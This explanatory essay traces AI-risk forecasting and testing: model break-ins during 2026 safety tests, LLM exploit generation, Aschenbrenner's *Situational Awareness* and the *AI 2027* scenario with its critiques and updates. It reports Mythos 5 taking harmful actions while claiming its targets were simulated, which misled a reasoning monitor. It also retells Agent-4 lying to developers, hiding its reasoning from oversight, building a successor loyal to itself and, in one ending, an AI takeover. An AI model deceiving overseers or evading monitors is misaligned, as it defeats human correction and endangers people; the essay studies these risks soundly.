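Anthropic at first blamed the setup more than the models, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic (2026) reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

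These companies ran tests to measure a danger and prepare for it, and the tests themselves did harm. Kang's group had reproduced its targets in sealed environments to avoid such harm. A leak in such an environment might have mattered little with GPT-4, but a model that can find its own way out needs much stronger containment.

### Attack and defence in 2026

Rohlf's doubt about copied exploits no longer applies to the best models. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan gave two agents a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The flaw had no public exploit, so the agents had to work one out by reading the code and experimenting. They solved most versions of the task in less than an hour. Unlike the Illinois group in 2024, Heelan published the code and raw data, so others can check his results.

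Known flaws have also become more dangerous. An update that repairs a flaw shows attackers where it was. Mandiant, a security firm, found in 2020 that 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit, which gave slow organisations some time to install the update. Anthropic has since given Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security updates for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them on its own.

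Open models have overtaken GPT-4. Every open model in the Illinois tests scored zero, but in Forescout's 2026 tests, Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, was one of the two most capable. A company can add safeguards to a model that it runs on its own computers, but it has little control over one that anybody can download.

Defenders use the same ability. Forescout found four unknown flaws in a network program, including one its own experts had missed in an earlier manual search. It also reports that Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses a model closed to the public, has found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, Irregular describes three more that it found by accident while building tests, all of which have since been fixed. A security blog post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation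 is the new normal*, argues that agents favour attackers for now, because developers will struggle at first with a flood of valid bug reports.

### What prompted the safeguards

Kang wanted his work to influence policy. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, reports that Kang had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff. He proposed offering a limited version of each model to the public and a less restricted one to approved developers. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was always working to make its systems more robust, but made no new commitments.

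Project Glasswing looks like a version of Kang's proposal, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it. The project came roughly two years later, the idea is simple, and a model's ability to find thousands of unknown flaws is reason enough to restrict access to it.

His group's influence on testing is easier to show. The US AI Safety Institute helped develop CVE-Bench, and OpenAI used the benchmark to assess GPT-5.3-Codex. Britain had founded its own institute in November 2023, three months before the first paper, so the papers did not start government testing. They also did not bring Open Philanthropy into the field. It helped pay for the first two papers and CVE-Bench, but it had already called for agent benchmarks in 2023.

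The companies tied many of their safeguards to the incidents. Anthropic wrote that the spying campaign had prompted it to improve its detection of cyberattacks and start work on an early-warning system. Anthropic also stopped all its cybersecurity tests within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. It has since added live monitoring, set stricter conditions for outside testers and given METR access for an independent inquiry. OpenAI (2026) responded to the Hugging Face break-in with tighter network controls, stronger confinement of its models and monitoring of their written reasoning. The incidents also led to fresh public calls for curbs on AI. The papers provided a warning and a way to measure the danger, but no company is known to have changed its safeguards because of them.

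Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the first three break-ins. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that its targets were simulated misled the monitor.

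## Situational Awareness, 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast of how AI agents would develop. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him that April. By his account, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and OpenAI considered this a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*).

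*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner thanked Holden Karnofsky and Ilya Sutskever, among others, for conversations that shaped his thinking. His sketch is closest to a scenario with dates, though a calculation replaces most of the story. It includes no code or design that a reader could build from.

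### Counting powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs". One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is roughly threefold. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counted growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. A training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM, the same as using ten times the computing power. The gains multiply, so their OOMs add. A tenfold gain in each gives 100 times the "effective compute", or 2 OOMs.

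| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| **Total** | **4.5–6 OOMs** | **3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5** |

Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude more effective compute had produced that jump, another five might produce a second one, from high-school student to expert. He therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

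Aschenbrenner's best guess, a gain of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in effective compute over GPT-4, is higher than his own trends imply. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs over four years. To reach 5 with his best guess of 2 for algorithms, he needed 3 OOMs of computing power, which he called plausible, instead of the 2 he called very likely. The extra OOM raises the forecast from 10,000 to 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

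Converting OOMs into ability is even less reliable. The comparison with schoolchildren is based on three models, and Aschenbrenner himself called it "highly imperfect". He defended it by noting that test scores had risen steadily with effective compute and that doubters had kept underestimating them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% to 50% in a year, after surveyed researchers had predicted minimal progress. That is good evidence that scores will keep rising, but it doesn't show what score a model would need to do a researcher's job. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to make a firmer conversion and estimates a gain of about one standard deviation of human ability per OOM. But that estimate is based partly on comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams, so it also depends on very few models.

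Aschenbrenner also worried that companies were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one large collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall, but guessed that companies would find ways for models to learn more from less data, for instance by practising on problems.

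Aschenbrenner had once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI in this particular decade. He changed his mind because spending on AI can't keep multiplying. A company can go from a $1 million training run to a $100 billion cluster of chips only once, and after that its budget can grow little faster than the economy. If the current rapid growth did not produce AGI within five to ten years, he thought AGI might be a long way off.

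### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" to mean removing limits that keep people from using a model's full ability. Early chatbots had to answer hard mathematics problems more or less instantly, which a person would also do badly. Letting a model write out its steps could help as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. He also cited METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released on 20%, and a version with better training, tools and scaffolding on nearly 40%. He left unhobbling out of his total because he had no good way to convert it into orders of magnitude.

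Three limits still separated a chatbot from a colleague:

1. A chatbot resembles an employee who arrived five minutes ago. It needs to take in the company's documents, messages and code.
2. It can't think for long. Aschenbrenner guessed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred, or a few minutes' worth.
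3. It can't use a computer as a person does, to join video calls, send email and run ordinary programs.

Without those limits, a company would have what he called a "drop-in remote worker", an agent it could hire like a person and leave alone for weeks to finish a project. He expected businesses to adopt these agents suddenly because, unlike weaker tools, they would not require businesses to reorganise their work first.

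Seth Herd had imagined something similar after seeing AutoGPT, but he expected more from scaffolds. Aschenbrenner thought a little extra training might teach models to plan and to correct their own mistakes. He was closer to what happened, since much of the later progress came from training models to plan and use tools.

### A hundred million researchers

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Aschenbrenner then gave his remote worker a job in AI research, which consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results, all on a computer. His argument went as follows:

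1. By 2027, AI companies would have tens of millions of the chips that run AI models.
2. Those chips could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million human researchers, when a leading laboratory employed a few hundred.
3. The automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so research might go only ten times faster.
4. At that speed, a decade of progress in algorithms would take a year. At 0.5 OOMs a year, that is 5 OOMs, or another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

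Aschenbrenner thought the shortage of chips was the most important obstacle, and he credited his friend James Bradbury with the best statement of it. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models. Bradbury attributed this to their lack of computing power. If he was right, adding millions of automated researchers without more chips would not help much either. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics work on other problems and don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He added that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues had told him that avoiding bugs and pointless runs would cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10. His point about unpublished methods partly supports Bradbury, since laboratory staff learned many of those methods by running experiments for which academics lacked the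 computing power.

Partial automation would also speed up research less than it seems. If AI did 70% of a researcher's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times faster. Aschenbrenner accepted this and expected the last part of the job to delay full automation by a couple of years.

The remaining question in Good's argument is whether the gains shrink with each round. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while a leading laboratory's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold. If the next hundredfold improvement again requires only ten times the effort, and each improvement allows 100 times as many automated researchers, progress speeds up. But the laboratories' computing power also grew enormously in those four years, and some of the progress must have come from the experiments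 this allowed. Automated researchers would not get the same growth in chips, so his estimate probably exaggerates how much labour alone can achieve.

### His dates, checked in 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about hardware have held up well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. That is half an order of magnitude, the same as his trend for training. He also predicted that companies would invest trillions of dollars by 2030. In April 2026 a CNBC story, cited in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, reported that big technology companies' capital spending might exceed $1 trillion in 2027 alone. In Carnegie's own model of data centre construction, the time it takes to get electricity matters most. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on power, but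 also shows that better software can't remove every bottleneck.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 times a year later, and by 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029. Ajeya Cotra's conclusion that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already doubled fits the first of these stages, though it covers only one company. His date for AGI, the end of 2027, has not yet arrived.

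The political forecasts look weaker. The Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of these laboratories, but this does not establish that anyone stole a breakthrough.

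In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily. No such programme existed at the start of December 2026. Anthropic was instead preparing to list its shares at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He had also expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to push Washington into action. The break-ins during safety tests in 2026 were a milder version of this and led to calls for regulation more than for a merger. A blogger's scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also rates his forecasts on computing and energy above those on politics.

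### Readers and the call for a Manhattan Project

Axios summarised the essay for a general readership within three weeks of its publication, and that September the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at Stanford (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*, 2024). Goldman's Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025), credited him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." This shows that people paid attention to him, but not that they changed their timelines. A later experiment tested for such a change by giving experts an excerpt to read.

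In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner's essay had predicted five months earlier that officials would ask for such a programme. But *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. It credits him with taking the idea mainstream but does not trace the commission's recommendation to him. He may well have made the proposal sound less strange in Washington, but so far the only evidence of a link is the timing.

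### A fund built on the forecast

The essay's link to Aschenbrenner's investment fund is much clearer, since he launched the fund alongside the essay and gave it the same name. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blog post that draws on official filings, gives 1 November 2024 as the date of the fund's first sale to investors. The fund's early backers were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

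The fund's investments followed the essay's argument that electricity and chips would limit AI. By March 2026 its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and it had also bought shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power (Fortune 2026). Goldman put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg 2026) reports that it later reached $45 billion, but the later Hedgeweek report says only that it managed more than $20 billion before its crisis.

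That crisis came in July 2026. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, and when AI shares fell sharply, its banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at a discount of more than 10%. The fund lost 67% in a month but was still up 80% for the year. On 19 November 2026 Hedgeweek reported its size as more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and might raise more money in 2027.

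The backers' money is documented evidence of influence, since they invested in a fund that Aschenbrenner had built on the essay's thesis. The fund's later growth is weaker evidence of how many people he persuaded, because rising share prices and borrowing can enlarge a fund without persuading anyone new. The fund's money also did not all pay for construction. When a fund buys CoreWeave shares on the stock market, the cash goes to the previous owner, although a higher share price makes it easier for CoreWeave to raise money. Buying new shares from a private company such as Anthropic would fund that company directly.

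The wider building boom had begun before the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner opened the essay by describing how companies' plans had already grown from $10 billion clusters to trillion-dollar ones. He stood to profit if investors believed him, which is a reason to check his numbers but not to dismiss them. Within two months of the essay's publication, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed scrutiny.

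### The danger of a national race

Aschenbrenner presented the government project mainly as a prediction, but he also argued for it. He wrote that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argued that a secure lead over China would give the United States time to solve safety problems. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China could still build it first.

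*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison with the atomic bomb. Its writer asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Scaffolds are a poor candidate because a few engineers at the writer's start-up built a good one in a few months. Advanced chips are much harder to make, but a government can restrict their export without taking over the companies that train models.

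Aschenbrenner's own premises suggest a more serious objection, that the race itself would be dangerous. If the winner could disarm everyone else, China's leaders would have the same reason to race as America's, and a reason to sabotage an American project that was about to succeed. He expected the data centres to need protection from sabotage or even attack. He also imagined officials having to decide whether ambiguous safety results justified delaying the next model by three months, just as they heard that China had stolen the current one and was racing ahead. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on safety, and a government that started a project to win would find that hard. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government would manage such decisions well, but he trusted start-ups less.

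A Manhattan Project for AI could start the race that its supporters want to win if China would not otherwise race. But if China would race anyway, American restraint might give China the lead.

A warning about AI can become an argument for building it faster when it includes a human rival. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* located the danger in a machine with the wrong goals, and delay helps because it gives researchers more time to solve the problem. Aschenbrenner also called the control of superintelligence an unsolved problem and warned that failure could be catastrophic, but he added the danger that a human rival might build it first, which delay makes worse. Sam Altman had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015.

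Readers could also act on the forecast without acting on the warning. An investor who believed Aschenbrenner's numbers could immediately buy shares in a power company and profit if the forecast was right, but funding research on controlling superintelligence offered no comparable return.

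## AI 2027, 2025–2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner relied mostly on calculations to argue that AI progress would accelerate rapidly. Ten months later, on 3 April 2025, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published a similar forecast as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company month by month as its agents take over AI research. It has two endings, and almost everyone dies in the one that Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered more likely.

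Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. He had some credibility as a forecaster because of a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

### From coding agent to misaligned successor

The company, OpenBrain, trains agents that are especially good at AI research, so that each one can help build the next. AI 2027 measures this help by how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it could with human researchers alone.

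| Date in the story | Agent | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 times |

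Agent-3 adds a great deal of labour but only a small gain in speed. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. But research also requires chips to run experiments on and "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. About half of past progress came from more computing power, so AI 2027 estimates that improving algorithms four times as fast only about doubles the overall pace. Agent-4 has research taste, and its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people. Aschenbrenner had expected automated researchers to speed up progress about tenfold.

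Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its developers intended. OpenBrain rewards it mainly for completing hard tasks. The company also tries to reward honesty, but in most fields it can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 develops a drive to succeed and to advance AI, and it follows OpenBrain's rules only as far as it has to.

Nobody can see this happening, because Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese" rather than English, and neither the staff nor Agent-3, which supervises it, can read this internal code. In 2023, Seth Herd hoped that language-model agents would be easier to control because they plan in plain words. In the story, OpenBrain gives up that advantage for better performance.

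OpenBrain assigns Agent-4 to design Agent-5, and Agent-4 designs a successor that will serve Agent-4. Agent-4 never tries to escape. OpenBrain's safety team finds that even Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive on other people's servers, the danger ARC Evals tested for, but the plot doesn't depend on this.

### The vote and the two endings

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. China is therefore only months behind when OpenBrain's researchers discover that a later model, Agent-4, has been lying to them about research that could have exposed its real goals. Somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

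In the race ending of "AI 2027", the US government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs themselves. Robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people, and it kills them with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to a design that reasons in readable text, catches the misalignment and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Luckily, the committee uses its power fairly well.

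Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admired the scenario and told many people to read it. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) he called the race ending the only realistic one and complained of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. Eli Lifland, a co-author, more or less agrees. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode released in August 2026, that the team had tried to write a happy ending in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not come up with believable politics for it.

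Lifland also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, the most famous event in the story. He puts the chance below 50%, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources.

### Why they wrote a story

AI 2027 went through several drafts, each written from scratch by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending. The project also included about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

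Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 takes the form of a story partly because people often said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out how it would happen. He said a concrete story lets readers who disagree point to the step that seems wrong. He also thought that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that more people read it to the end.

Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular kind of goal that Agent-4 develops. The date has the same problem. To explain it, the authors supposed that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30% chance. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the story, but any of them would delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

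A forecaster's most likely year for an event can be earlier than their median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When AI 2027 came out, its authors' most likely year for AGI was roughly 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later.

### What readers took from it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the project's own round-up, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025). Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's show. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario but cautioned that nobody can foresee the future.

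AI 2027's best-known reader was the American vice-president, JD Vance. Axios' *First look* (2026) states that he read it, and he seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. He did not dismiss a pause, but he worried that China would not pause too. American officials had seen China as the rival in every important technology for years, so he can't have got that view from the scenario. He may have got from it the idea that AI could escape human control, though one interview is weak evidence even for that.

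When New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on *Interesting Times*, he said he had spent about two hours thinking "pretty dark thoughts" before he put the subject aside because of his job and children. Visitor counts would not distinguish him from someone who changed careers.

Lifland told AXRP that the size of the response to AI 2027 was at roughly the 90th percentile of his expectations. He believed that many readers had started to take seriously the possibility that AI might advance very quickly, and that newcomers to AI safety now arrived with a clearer picture of the danger. But the title had drawn more attention to the date than he expected, and some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median forecast.

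He was also disappointed by how little good work the scenario had inspired. The project had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, but the entries were less exciting than he had hoped. One early attempt, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, described a crash, a conflict over Taiwan and protests that together delayed the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The authors had wanted people to debate several detailed futures, but most of the debate was about their scenario.

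Lifland was well placed to notice these things, but he relied on his impressions of readers who contacted him and had no record of their timelines before and after reading. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that many people had pushed their timelines back during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. If the scenario led readers to expect AI sooner, many of them probably moved their dates back again afterward.

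### A curve that reaches infinity

The statistical model published to support AI 2027's dates received the most detailed criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's method and code. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario until its predictions failed, but decided to respond when it kept spreading.

AI 2027's forecasting model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One of its two methods used METR's time horizon for tasks completed with 80% reliability. This method started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The model assigned about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and a similar probability to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

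On the faster curve, ten doublings take about 29 months instead of 45 and bring the horizon to 256 hours. The total time for any number of doublings cannot exceed 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and the formula's results are meaningless after that.

The starting point and the target then hardly matter. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years would still get there by the same date. Peter Johnson, a reader who had noticed the problem earlier, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date was still in 2026. titotal also objected that AI 2027 had simply chosen the figure of 10%, one of the most influential numbers in the model, and allowed for no uncertainty in it.

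The authors conceded that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said they meant it only for AI near the present level. An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. This explains why the curve might bend upwards eventually, but not why it would do so by 2029. The authors' second method, which they trusted more, depended less on the curve.

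Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but he rejected the suggestion that such forecasts aren't worth making. The team later also found an error in a graph they had shared. Another review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. titotal showed that the model gave much weaker support for the date than it appeared to. This doesn't settle whether the date was wrong, since Kokotajlo had arrived at it by intuition before the team built the model.

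Steve Newman, another critic, focused on what happens after AI can code. AI 2027 estimated that human researchers alone would need about a hundred years to get from there to superintelligence. In the story it takes about a year, with AI speeding up research by as much as 250 times. If even 1% of the work can't be sped up, research as a whole can go at most 100 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered for the authors that by then the AI would be better than people at every part of research, so no human task would be left to slow it down. He agreed that a shortage of chips for experiments could be a serious limit, and he thought the important question was how far better judgement could make up for it.

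### Fiction, marketing and policy

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims about AGI, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". When Kokotajlo said his expected dates had slipped, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. Marcus wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt cheated.

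In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The note was accurate, and titotal had made the same point in June. But many more people see the title than the note, and the authors had little reason to complain when readers took the year in the title as the prediction.

Marcus's claim about policy is harder to support. He thought the White House took its ideas from podcasts that had promoted the scenario, and he heard the scenario's themes in official talking points. But the chief executives of AI companies were also predicting AGI within about five years, and they had much better access to the White House than a small non-profit.

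Marcus also called stories like this "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe that AGI is close will give those companies more money. The authors wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI", but a frightening forecast can attract money whatever its author wants, as Aschenbrenner's did for his fund. Still, Marcus named no investor whom *AI 2027* had persuaded, and investors hardly needed persuading. By spring 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company without a product, was already worth $30 billion.

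A related objection is that a story about a race can help to start one. In *AI 2027*, the committee is under pressure to keep going because China is close behind, and an official who finds this convincing may decide to hurry. *AI 2027* states on its website that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the aim was accuracy. The plot also gives little reason to race, since everyone dies even though America wins. It could still encourage a reader who believes the dates and the Chinese spying but doubts that AI will turn on its makers, because the only danger that reader still sees in the story is losing the race.

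### The authors' dates move later, then earlier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had wanted people to check their predictions, and in February 2026 they checked the first batch themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the story. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, and the best model had reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

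The 65% figure comes from grouping the predictions by subject before averaging. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, though the authors thought this a worse measure. By July, new data had raised their preferred figure to about 75%. In the story, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and December 2028.

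The AI 2027 team's forecasts changed more than its grades did. Around the turn of 2026, the team released a new model with later dates for the "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
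| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The delay in the first row is larger than it looks, because Lifland's April 2025 median of 2030 was for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave their reasons for the earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's new measurements showed time horizons growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take one year.

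By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a method that relied less on time horizons. It started from how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo guessed that they were working 2 times as fast as they would without AI, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His median was earlier, partly because he expected the doublings to get faster.

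METR then assessed that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

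The update forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, would arrive in 2027. All its authors agreed on that year, though in August Kokotajlo had given such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance of an AI that could do all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

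The five-month lead is much less certain than the direction of the change. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speedup is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a little over 1.2 times, roughly the level the scenario gave OpenBrain in early 2026. Reality would then be most of a year behind the scenario.

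These changes show that measurements and new models influenced the authors, but they aren't evidence that the scenario influenced anyone else. The authors cited METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their November forecasts. Publishing *AI 2027* also affected their thinking by attracting critics such as Johnson and titotal, who found mistakes in the model.

### AI 2040

The authors moved from warning to proposing with *AI 2040: Plan A*, another detailed scenario, published on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

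*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists four principles behind the deal:

1. The two governments ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so progress continues at something like its historical pace.
2. Developers publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights".
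3. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that none has an overwhelming lead.
4. Each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal, for instance with a kill switch, so that neither gains by breaking it.

The plan addresses the main problem the *AI 2027* committee faced, which was having to judge ambiguous evidence in secret while a rival was a few months behind. Lifland thought writing a scenario was a good way to design a treaty because the writer has to work out each rule and how each country would try to get around it.

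One reader of the announcement objected that publishing every training method would be a large information hazard. If somebody found an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, the reader argued, controls on big data centres would no longer protect anyone, so the spread of research should be restricted instead. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter added that if two governments shared a secret algorithm, either could run it without the other's knowledge. The danger depends largely on whether efficient algorithms can be found without enormous computing power. A third commenter thought this unlikely because around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

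Semafor's columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", with leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed, but wondered whether its optimism might persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that the aim had been careful analysis rather than persuasion. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance and considered an all-out race the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50%.

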